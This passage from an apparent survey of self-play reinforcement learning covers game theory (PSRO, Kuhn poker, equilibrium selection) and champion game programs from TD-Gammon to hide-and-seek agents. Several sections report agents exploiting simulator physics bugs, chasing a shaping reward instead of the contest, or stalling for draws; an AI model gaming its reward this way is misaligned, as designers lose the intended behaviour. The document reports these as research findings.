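Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed a more general remedy, policy-space response oracles, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The method keeps a population of policies. In each round, it plays the policies against one another, records the results in a table, and chooses a mixture of the policies, such as an equilibrium of that table. It then trains a new policy to beat the mixture and adds that policy to the population.

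If the method starts with only rock in rock-paper-scissors, the first policy it adds is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next policy it adds is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats that mix, so the method stops with an exploitability of zero. By then it has added every strategy in the game, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that this is necessary in the worst case.

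The mixture of saved policies used as opponents determines the training method. Putting all the weight on the latest saved policy means training only against the predecessor, as in the table of five generations. Weighting all saved policies equally gives fictitious play.

The disc game shows a drawback of using the equilibrium. Once the population includes three agents in a ring around the centre, their equilibrium mixture draws with every possible opponent, and training stops even if the ring is tiny. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore trained each useful agent only against those it already beat or drew with, so that it built on its strengths. (Training agents against those they lost to made rock more like scissors and shrank the ring.) The researchers tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins. Their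 method produced stronger populations than training against the equilibrium mixture or the equal mixture, and self-play came last. But when they counted every agent self-play had produced, not just the last, self-play slightly outperformed both mixtures, so some of the benefit evidently comes from simply keeping old agents.

An incomplete population also gives a misleading picture of which strategy is best. For example, paper looks best in a population that contains only rock and paper.

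### Why self-play works as well as it does

Given such cycles, the success of self-play in Go and chess needs explaining. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggested that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles at that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, very wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

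"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies at middling levels of skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players each spend the opening placing stones on their own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number. Once both have read the other's number, they look up in a prearranged list which of them is to win, and the other loses on purpose. The list can name any winner for any pair, so it can arrange the players in a ring, and there are enough ways to place the stones to make the ring that long. No sensible person plays like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that a learner will meet them.

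The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players for each of the board games and other small games they tested. They did this by running search programs with different depths and random seeds, some of them set to lose. They then sorted the players into layers by finding the equilibrium mixture of the whole group, setting aside the players in it, and repeating this with the rest. The layers were largest at middling strength in all the games that people actually play, but in Blotto they kept growing towards the top.

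They also simulated training with populations of different sizes. At each step, the weakest player that beat the population on average replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. A single player was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population size was enough in the disc game.

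This makes it plausible that simple self-play is enough for a program that starts out strong, thanks to look-ahead search or human examples. But a sample of a thousand players drawn from two families of search program may miss the cycles that matter. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, and opponents trained specifically to beat superhuman Go programs have since done so. A narrow top also doesn't mean that strong players all play alike, because two players can get identical results against everybody and still play quite differently.

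### Poker with three cards

Harold Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a game small enough to work through by hand. Each player antes 1 and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the ante. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet 1, and the first player then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

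Neither player should call with the jack or fold the king, and betting with the queen gains nothing, because a jack will fold and a king will call. That leaves five probabilities to choose. The first player opens by betting with the jack at rate α (a bluff) and with the king at rate γ, and calls with the queen at rate β after checking. The second player bluffs with the jack after a check at rate ξ, and calls with the queen at rate η.

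| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | −1 + α(2 − 3η) |
| jack | king | −1 − α |
| queen | jack | 1 + ξ(3β − 2) |
| queen | king | −1 − β |
| king | jack | 1 + (1 − γ)ξ |
| king | queen | 1 + γη |

In the first row, for example, the jack loses 1 if it checks. If it bluffs it loses 2 when the queen calls and wins 1 when the queen folds. The six deals are equally likely, so the first player's average result E satisfies

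6E = α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ) − ξ.

If the second player sets ξ and η to 1/3, the first three terms vanish whatever the first player does. That leaves 6E = −1/3, so E = −1/18. With any other ξ and η, the first player can do better than −1/18, so the second player has to bluff with the jack exactly one time in three. If the second player never bluffs, the first player folds every queen to a bet and bets every king. The second player's best choice of η then limits the first player's winnings to 1/18 a hand, so the second player loses on average what optimal bluffing would have won. The need to bluff follows from the payoffs, given the rules on who may bet and when.

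For the first player, the same formula rearranges to

6E = α − β + η(γ − 3α) + ξ(3β − 1 − γ).

Setting γ = 3α and β = α + 1/3 makes E equal −1/18 again, whatever the second player's two rates are. This works for every α from 0 to 1/3. When α = 0, the first player never bets, even with the king. When α = 1/3, the first player bets every king, bluffs with a third of the jacks and calls with two thirds of the queens. Poker players would think of these as opposite temperaments, but their expected payoffs are the same.

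The difference can matter against a poor opponent. Suppose the opponent calls every bet with the jack, which is never right, and otherwise plays perfectly. A first player who never bets still loses an average of 1/18 a hand, while one who bets every king wins an average of 1/9.

### What decides when the payoffs do not

Kuhn found that the first player's freedom depends on the bet exactly equalling the ante. With an ante of 2, the first player must bluff with a jack one time in five if the bet is 1, and must never bet if it is 3. Kuhn also remarked that games with a single best strategy for each player lie arbitrarily close to any other game. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, similarly notes that a table of payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost always has just one equilibrium. The freedom may therefore exist only because of the particular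 payoffs chosen.

A reward for winning, however, takes only three values, +1, 0 and −1, so different moves often have the same value. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner, on an edge or in the centre leads to a draw with correct play, so the reward gives no basis for choosing among them.

Moon's examples show what fills the gap. If two moves always pay the same, a learner that breaks ties by taking the first on its list will end up always playing that one, while a learner that picks at random will play each half the time. A detail of the program that its author may never have thought about has become its style. In another example the row player has two moves and the column player three:

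| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player can hold the row player to 1/4 by choosing the third column, so the row player can use row 1 with any frequency from 1/4 to 3/4 and still get the game's value. Moon proved that in games like this, which have a range of equilibria that all use every move, fictitious play without prior beliefs approaches the range but never settles on a point in it.

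A win-loss reward does not determine the margin of victory, because a win at Go by half a point counts as much as one by fifty. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that replacing scores with wins, draws and losses does not change who beats whom but can change the equilibria. The reward also does not determine style when different styles earn the same result, as they do for the first player in Kuhn poker.

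Winning also does not fix how a program plays in positions that training never reaches. In Kuhn's game with an ante of 2 and a bet of 3, the first player never bets, so the second never has to answer a bet. The second player can call with the queen at any rate from 1/7 to 3/7 without giving the first player a reason to start betting. Real programs have far more freedom of this kind, since two strong players visit only a tiny share of the positions in Go. Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained against equilibrium mixtures may fail to generalise to parts of a game that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

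Winning also does not fix anything outside the rules. The table does not record how long a player takes, whether people can follow its reasoning, or whether it is pleasant to play against. A move that exists only because of a programming error, like the one in Gate Race, is included in the table like any other move.

### Which side of the road

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player does not need to know which equilibrium the opponent has chosen. Any equilibrium strategy for the row player guarantees that player a payoff of at least v, the value of the game, and any equilibrium strategy for the column player limits the row player's payoff to at most v. Any such pair therefore yields exactly v and is itself an equilibrium, even if the two strategies come from separate training runs.

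This fails when the players have a common interest. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) extended equilibrium beyond the zero-sum case. The table shows what changes, using the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road, with the first driver's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Second drives on the left | Second drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| First drives on the left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
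| First drives on the right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

The game has one equilibrium in which both drivers keep left and another in which both keep right. In a third, each driver tosses a coin, for an average score of −4.5. Two copies trained together will almost certainly settle on one side and score 1, with the side determined by chance events early in training. If a second pair trains separately and the drivers then swap partners, there is a one-in-two chance that the new partners drive on different sides and meet head-on. The average score after swapping is therefore −4.5, even though every driver has learned an equilibrium strategy. More self-play would not help, because the problem doesn't affect the scores within either pair. A program that will drive among people has to get their convention from somewhere other than the reward.

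Lanctot and colleagues found a milder form of this in simulated grid worlds. Agents that learned together overfitted to their training partners, and the overfitting was worse when the agents could see less of their surroundings.

The guarantee no longer holds when a zero-sum game has a third player. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) analyses Kuhn's game with three players and four cards. In the equilibria it describes, the second player always loses 1/48 a hand, but by bluffing more can move up to 1/96 a hand from the first player to the third without changing its own result. The second player's reward therefore gives it no reason to favour either opponent. If the players use strategies from different equilibria, the second player can lose 1/32 a hand. Fast methods exist for finding an equilibrium in two-player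 zero-sum games, but with three or more players the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

Learning by trial and error also weakens the guarantees for two players. Robinson's proof assumes that each player finds the exact best reply, but a training run may not find it. Lanctot and colleagues note that fictitious play can tolerate approximate replies. Czarnecki and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which training produces a policy that beats its current opponents but is very weak against all other opponents.

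In a large game, nobody can calculate how exploitable the finished program is. Li and colleagues could do it for their small card and dice games by going through every possible line of play. For Go or StarCraft, researchers have to train an opponent against the program and measure how much it wins. The program is at least that exploitable, but a better-trained opponent might win more, even if the first one won nothing.

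## What champion-level programs found on their own

Backgammon, Go, StarCraft and Stratego are too large for anyone to solve as Kuhn solved his poker, so nobody can list the behaviour that winning at them requires. The evidence comes from programs that reached champion level and from experts' assessments of their play. Judging this evidence requires knowing what people built into each program, because a program did not find a tactic by trying to win if somebody supplied the tactic or encouraged it with extra reward.

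### Backgammon from random moves

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. If a checker is alone on a point, an opponent who lands there sends it back to the start. A win is called a "gammon" and counts double if the loser has not taken any checkers off the board.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned to judge backgammon positions by playing both sides at IBM. For each position it estimated the chances of four results, a plain win or a gammon for either player, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move it changed the network's weights w by this rule:

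w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Y_t is the estimate at move t, so the first bracket is how much the latest position changed the estimate. The gradient ∇_w Y_k is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and α is a small step size. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The position just before the rise gets the full correction, the one before that gets 0.7 of it, and the next one back gets 0.49. A position ten moves before the one that got the full correction gets about 0.03.

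This closely resembles Samuel's delta, except that the actual result replaces Y_{t+1} at the end of the game. A network that rated every position the same, like the square-counting program Samuel had worried about, would show no error until the last move, when the result would correct it.

The network began by playing at random, and random games can last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 for games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers, protect its own and build blocking points. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board was about as strong as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on experts' games. Its weights had also formed patterns that resembled useful features of the game, which Samuel had never managed to make his program generate.

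In the versions of TD-Gammon that played champions, Tesauro also included Neurogammon's hand-made features, a short look-ahead search, and a formula from the 1970s for deciding when to double the stakes. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

TD-Gammon learned some openings that nobody had taught it. For 30 years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, leaving it exposed in the hope of building a strong point there. TD-Gammon rated separating its two rearmost checkers more highly. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old play had virtually disappeared from competition. In the final match of the 1988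 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. For the same position, TD-Gammon chose to move two defensive checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point, which looked like a worse place for them, and estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point.

That figure came from a rollout, in which TD-Gammon played each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. This is not an independent check, because a program that evaluates a kind of position wrongly may also misplay it in the rollout. Tesauro acknowledged this concern, but replied that rollouts had proved trustworthy in most normal positions even when the program was only of intermediate strength. The tournament results are separate evidence, although a player who uses an unfamiliar opening also benefits from surprise.

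Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and judged its positional sense far better than his own. He and Robertie both found it weaker in technical endings, and Samuel's program had also been clumsy at finishing games.

### How much credit the learning rule deserves

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair argued that Tesauro's success came mostly from the game itself and from self-play. They replaced his learning rule with hill climbing, about the crudest method available. It starts with a champion network whose 3,980 weights are all zero and adds random noise to make a challenger. The two play pairs of games with the same dice rolls, swapping sides. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, the champion's weights move 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The process then repeats,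 with a stricter test later on. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences.

Pollack and Blair thought self-play usually fails because the two sides settle into what they called a mediocre stable state. Each copy avoids exposing its weaknesses, for instance by heading for a draw or always playing the same sort of game, and neither learns anything more. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep forcing players into positions they would not have chosen. When their best network played against itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two armies were in contact, so nearly every move had consequences to learn from. Cycles appeared (the round 45,000 champion beat the round 70,000 champion, which beat the round 85,000 champion, which beat the round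 45,000 champion), but they did not stop the general improvement.

They concluded that Tesauro's learning rule had helped without being essential, and that their players were nearly as good as his 1992 networks. They had not been able to test those networks. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, did so:

| Network | Wins against Pubeval |
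|---|---|
| Hill climbing, typical | 40% |
| Hill climbing, best | 45% |
| Hill climbing, best in Tesauro's repetition | 41% |
| Temporal difference, 10 hidden units | 51% |
| Temporal difference, 20 hidden units (the size Pollack and Blair used) | 56% |
| Temporal difference, 40 hidden units | 60% |

He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% is about as wide as the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. He suspected the cause was the size of the network's weights. When hill climbing stopped improving, they were still so small that the network was in effect adding up fixed values for each feature of the board. Such a sum cannot represent how the 7 point is valuable early in the game but a liability once the other checkers are home.

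Tesauro plainly wins the exchange on strength, but his figures have no bearing on the argument about dice. He had made that argument himself in 1995, when he warned that in a game without chance a self-taught program could develop "some horrible strategy" that looks sound only against itself. The dice probably explain why self-play made progress at all, and the learning rule probably explains why it went far enough to teach experts something. A hill climber that gives each point a fixed value would have had little chance of discovering when the 17 point is a good place to be.

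### Go and chess

Go has no dice, so AlphaGo and its successors needed another source of variety, and they got it partly from their search. At each step AlphaZero's search explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average forecast after that move so far, p(a) the probability the network gave it, n(a) the number of times the search has tried it, N the total number of tries and c a constant.

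If c is 1 and N is 1,600, √N is 40. A favoured move with a p of 0.5 that the search has already tried 999 times gets a bonus of 0.5 × 40/1,000 = 0.02. An untried move with a p of 0.02 gets 0.8, so the search will try it unless the favoured move's forecasts are much better. But an untried move with a p of 0.0001 gets only 0.004, and the search could pass over it indefinitely. DeepMind therefore added random noise during self-play to the probabilities of the moves available in the current board position. The noise occasionally raises the probability of a move the network rates as unlikely. If that move turns out well, the search tries it more often and gives it a higher probability. The network then learns to suggest the move without the noise, and no person has to think of it first.

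AlphaGo, the program that played the most famous machine move in Go, first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs and only then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players ordinarily consider that too high, because it lets the opponent take secure territory underneath. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn and then worked with DeepMind, said that no human would play it and called it beautiful. DeepMind reported that the program estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search and the forecasts it had learned from self-play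 outweighed what it had learned from human games.

AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind reported that during training the program found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, used them for a time, and later favoured variations that people did not use. It learned ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners are taught in their first lessons, only late in training. In chess, Silver and colleagues tracked the twelve most popular human openings through AlphaZero's self-play. The program discovered all twelve, and it played some, such as the French Defence, often early in training but rarely afterwards.

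These rediscoveries are good evidence that the openings come partly from the game itself and not only from tradition. The abandonments are harder to interpret. A program may drop an opening because it has found a refutation, or because another opening scores slightly better against the program's current version. If both openings lead to a draw with best play, that play earns the same reward from either one.

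When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played endgame moves that gave points away, because its reward was +1 for any win, whatever the margin. Suppose one move leads to a win by 20 points 95% of the time, and another to a win by half a point 97% of the time. A program trained on this reward would choose the second. If every move wins 99% of the time, the reward gives no advantage to moves that keep points. Spectators sometimes mistook the moves that gave points away for errors, and could tell little from the final margin about how far ahead AlphaGo had been. In May 2017 AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point.

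People who study Go with a program generally want it to keep points rather than give them away. David Wu's KataGo, released in 2019, also predicts the final score and adds a small bonus for a larger expected margin. The bonus levels off as the lead grows, so that the program will not risk a won game for a few extra points. Wu had to supply this preference about how to win, much as Bansal and colleagues rewarded their goalkeeper for staying on its feet.

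### Video games with more human help

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in a restricted version with 17 heroes instead of more than a hundred. The program used no human games, but human-written scripts handled some decisions, including which items to buy. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) contrasts OpenAI Five's dense, hand-designed rewards with training on wins and losses alone. OpenAI rewarded the agents for gold, experience, kills and damaged buildings as well as for winning, and subtracted the other team's average reward so that the two teams could not both gain by helping each other.

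The play surprised professionals. The team gave up its own safe part of the map to take over the enemy's. It gave early gold and experience to support heroes, who normally go without. Against OG, it repeatedly paid to revive dead heroes immediately, at stages when human teams would have saved the money.

It is uncertain how much of this came from trying to win. The reward for gold counted what an agent earned and subtracted nothing when it spent the money, so that term did not discourage spending. Quick revivals may help a team win anyway. OpenAI's victory shows only that a team with this habit could beat the best team in the world.

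DeepMind's AlphaStar relied on people in another way: it started by imitating nearly a million human games. StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies, and an untrained program acting at random will hardly ever complete the long chain of steps that produces an advanced unit. During self-play, DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for straying far from the imitation and sometimes rewarded it for following a building order taken from a human game. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's factions, placing it above 99.8% of ranked players.

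AlphaStar's training league included three main agents, three exploiters that practised only against the main agents, and six that looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind occasionally reset exploiters to the policy trained to imitate human players so that they could find new lines of attack. In an earlier league, risky early attacks were popular at first but became less common as agents learned to defend against them.

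That earlier version of AlphaStar interested professionals by building more workers than its bases could efficiently use. Conventional advice treated this as waste, but it may have left the program with spares when an opponent killed some. In a live game in January 2019, the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, exposed a fault by repeatedly flying a small force to the edge of AlphaStar's base and away again. Each time, the program marched its whole army home, and it lost the game. Its agents had played one another for the equivalent of many years, but apparently none had exploited this mistake enough for training to correct it.

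### Stratego and a game of generals

Programs took longer to play Stratego well. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, learns the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights one of their own, and wins by capturing the enemy Flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the Gravon website in April 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes the former world champion Vincent de Boer, one of its co-authors, as saying that DeepNash's level surprised him and that he would expect it to do very well at the World Championship. At the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it overall.

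*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives those figures and explains why the first ones looked better. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

Their own program, Ataraxos, faced a harder test in 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew that it would not adapt to him. On top of his fee, he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It had learned from 163 million games against itself, with no human examples, using less than $8,000 of computing.

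One of the program's networks learned to arrange the pieces, another learned to move them, and a third learned to guess the hidden ones so that the program could search ahead. People did decide how quickly the program's play should become less random. Training penalised the move network for departing from random legal moves, heavily at first, then less and less. When Sokota and colleagues relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast, but then its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

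Players noticed many unusual things about how Ataraxos played. It put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and hid its Flag in the back corners, which people think are hard to defend. It kept its Scouts until late in the game. It rarely made some common bluffs, but made others that people consider too risky. When it was losing, it stalled and pestered in ways that some players found rude, and it took gambles that struck them as arrogant. It also seemed uncannily lucky to them.

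The stalling is the easiest to explain, since it works for the same reason as the shuffling in Gate Race. On the site where Niemeijer played, a game is drawn after 200 moves without a battle. Ataraxos was also more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening when pressing on looked unfavourable. The reward doesn't account for manners, and human players who avoid stalling are following a convention that isn't in the game's rules. The match shows that the program's arrangements work, but not that the conventional ones are worse. These descriptions are also impressions. Sokota and colleagues measured how often the program surrounds its Flag with Bombs (about two thirds of the time), but they gave no matching figure for human champions.

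In 2026 Straka and colleagues trained an agent to play Generals.io with even less help. In this fast online game, two armies spread over a grid, mostly out of each other's sight, and each tries to capture the other's base. The agent trained only against its current self, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers helped it only by starting the bases a few squares apart and gradually separating them, because random players almost never find a distant base. After a week of training on four graphics processors and two months on the public ladder, it had won 946 of 1,147 rated games and come first in all ten weekly tables. It won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever.

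An earlier agent for the same game had needed a hand-made reward. Its developers reported that without one, self-play settled on an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit, and the agent with the extra reward won 71.9% of games against the one without. The new agent became the strongest player on the ladder with only a reward for winning. In a controlled comparison, with four training runs for each reward, Straka and colleagues found that hand-made rewards gave a lead of 150 rating points after 24 hours and 90 after 48. Some of the weakness that seems to come from rewarding only wins may therefore disappear with longer training. However, the two agents also had different networks and training methods, and the comparison measured strength, not aggression.

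### Famous moves as evidence

Of the thousand or so moves Lee and AlphaGo played in their five games, people remember move 37 because AlphaGo won and an expert called the move beautiful. If AlphaGo had lost, the same move might have been remembered as a blunder. Humans also play one-in-10,000 moves. According to DeepMind, the program gave about the same odds to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, a wedge in the centre that it failed to handle, and Lee won that game. A fair test of originality would use positions chosen before anyone knew the result and apply the same standard to both players.

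Controlled comparisons are even rarer. DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on expert games, and found that the human-trained one predicted professional moves better but played worse. This links unfamiliar play to strength, but any much stronger player will depart from the habits of weaker ones, however it learned. To separate the effect of self-play from that of skill, researchers would need programs of equal strength with different training, as well as several runs from different random starts. A habit that appears in every run probably owes something to the game, while one that appears in a single run may be an arbitrary convention, like which side of the road people drive on. Champion programs usually come from one or two long runs, which are too few to distinguish these cases.

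Novelty also depends on whose games are used for comparison. Backgammon experts knew they could split their back checkers but had decided against it. Professionals who found OpenAI Five's habits strange had learned their own in the full game, with over a hundred heroes. That standard changes over time. By 1995 almost every backgammon expert was splitting the back checkers in the opening, so a program that learned to do it then would have surprised nobody.

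## Tools, tricks and physics errors in simulated worlds

Researchers who build their own simulated world write its rules, whereas backgammon, Go and StarCraft came with rules written by other people. The researchers can therefore remove a wall or a reward, train again and compare the results. They also write the world's physics, and learners often find the mistakes in it.

### Blocks, wrestlers and goalkeepers

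Karl Sims built such a world in 1994 and filled it with creatures made of rigid blocks. He evolved them instead of training them. His program generated random bodies with random control circuits, typically 300 at a time, kept the fifth that scored best, and filled the empty places with altered or combined copies of the survivors. In each contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature scored

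f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

and the second got the rest of the 2 points available. A creature one unit from the cube, with its opponent three units away, scored 1.5. If it shoved the opponent back to seven units, it scored 1.75 without getting any closer itself.

The formula therefore rewarded obstruction as well as speed, and creatures evolved both. Some covered the cube with their bodies, some pushed the opponent away, and the overall winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Tall creatures could have won by toppling onto the cube, so Sims made them start further back. He also warned that creatures would inevitably evolve to exploit any bug that let energy leak into the physics simulation. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes video outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

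Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers and penalty takers had fixed bodies and learned only how to move them. One wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. A penalty taker darted left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. In another game, a runner learned to duck past a blocker's raised hand. Nobody had rewarded any of these moves, and different random starts often led to different styles. The kind of stalling that helped in Gate Race could not help the wrestlers, because both received the same penalty for a draw as for a loss.

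Bansal and colleagues also trained a second group that never lost the hand-written starting reward for standing up and moving forward. These agents learned to collect that reward and neglected the contest. The wrestlers stood and drifted towards the middle of the ring. The goalkeeper stayed on its feet but did not defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose starting reward had faded to zero clearly beat this group.

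### Hide-and-seek

In the OpenAI study *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a square arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. All the agents used copies of the same network.

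A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At every later step each hider got +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers got the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the arena got −10. Agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents went through six phases. The game counts come from Baker and colleagues, except the last one, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

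| Phase | Games so far | New behaviour | What it changed for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | from the start | Seekers chase, hiders run | Hiders in the open lose points, so cover becomes valuable |
| 2. Forts | about 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Chasing no longer works, so seekers need a way over the barrier |
| 3. Ramps | about 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | A fort is safe only if no ramp is within reach |
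| 4. Ramp defence | about 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | Seekers can still climb at the edge, but the fort is far away |
| 5. Box surfing | about 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the fort | Every unlocked box is now a danger |
| 6. Surf defence | about 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | |

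The ramps show how this autocurriculum moves from one phase to the next. Before the hiders build forts, a seeker gains nothing by dragging a ramp, because it can find hiders by walking. Once the hiders are inside a closed fort, the seekers get a reward of −1 at every step, however well they chase. If a seeker happens to get over the wall from a ramp, the reward changes to +1, and training makes the actions that led there more likely.

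The last defence, locking every box, only partly worked. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because one or two hiders seldom had time to lock all the boxes. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider did.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final stage. According to Quanta Magazine, box surfing surprised them, but the first four strategies did not. Nobody had programmed the forts, but people who give agents boxes, ramps and a lock have some idea of what the agents might do with them, as the designer of Gate Race did when adding the wall.

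### What the progression depended on

The six phases appeared in three training runs with different random starts, but they also depended on choices unrelated to the reward.

The batch size is the number of ten-step excerpts from games used in each adjustment of the network. With the standard batch size of 64,000, training took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Training with 32,000 also reached it, but Baker and colleagues report that runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. In its own summary of the work, OpenAI says only that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted to them, so longer runs might have.

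Another was help from a second network, used only in training, which estimated future reward using information about the entire arena, including areas that walls hid from the agents. With the same amount of computation, but with this network limited to the information available to the agents, the agents did not progress beyond using ramps.

The number of phases also depended on how varied the training games were. With random walls, all six phases appeared even in games with one agent per side and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without the walls, training with varied teams produced four phases, and one-against-one games produced two, in which hiders ran away holding boxes as shields. Games without walls that always started from the same positions also produced two. The walls may have had such a large effect because a wall can serve as one side of a fort, which leaves hiders fewer boxes to move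 before the seekers are released.

The researchers then asked whether agents would handle objects as well without an opponent. They trained some by curiosity, with a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a situation for the Nth time, so a first visit earned 0.1 and a hundredth earned 0.01. A lone agent moved boxes a lot when the program counted only box positions as situations, but the boxes hardly moved when it counted everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, since there were always new situations to reach without them. A second curiosity method did slightly better. According to OpenAI, the curious agents moved things around without apparent direction, while the competing agents built shelters.

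This comparison favours competition over curiosity. Curiosity worked only when somebody specified that boxes were interesting. Hide-and-seek needed no such hint in its reward, but its designers had put boxes, ramps and a lock into a game where blocking a line of sight decides the score.

### Little of the skill carried over

Baker and colleagues used five new single-agent tasks to test what the agents had learned from hide-and-seek. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with agents trained by curiosity and agents trained from scratch.

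| Task | Agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | slightly better than both other groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as starting from nothing, but slower to learn |

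After hundreds of millions of games in which the score depended on shelters, the agents had no advantage at building a shelter around a cylinder. Agents from the first phase, before any had used a tool, moved objects about as well as agents from later phases. But memory improved with training, and agents from the sixth phase did 20% better than those from the first on the task of locking a box and returning.

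According to Baker and colleagues, the network had learned its skills in a tangled form that further training could not easily separate. Bansal and colleagues had a better result when they exposed a wrestler to simulated wind. In the lightest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. But the wrestler had mostly practised resisting pushes, so this test was much closer to its training than the cylinder test was to hide-and-seek.

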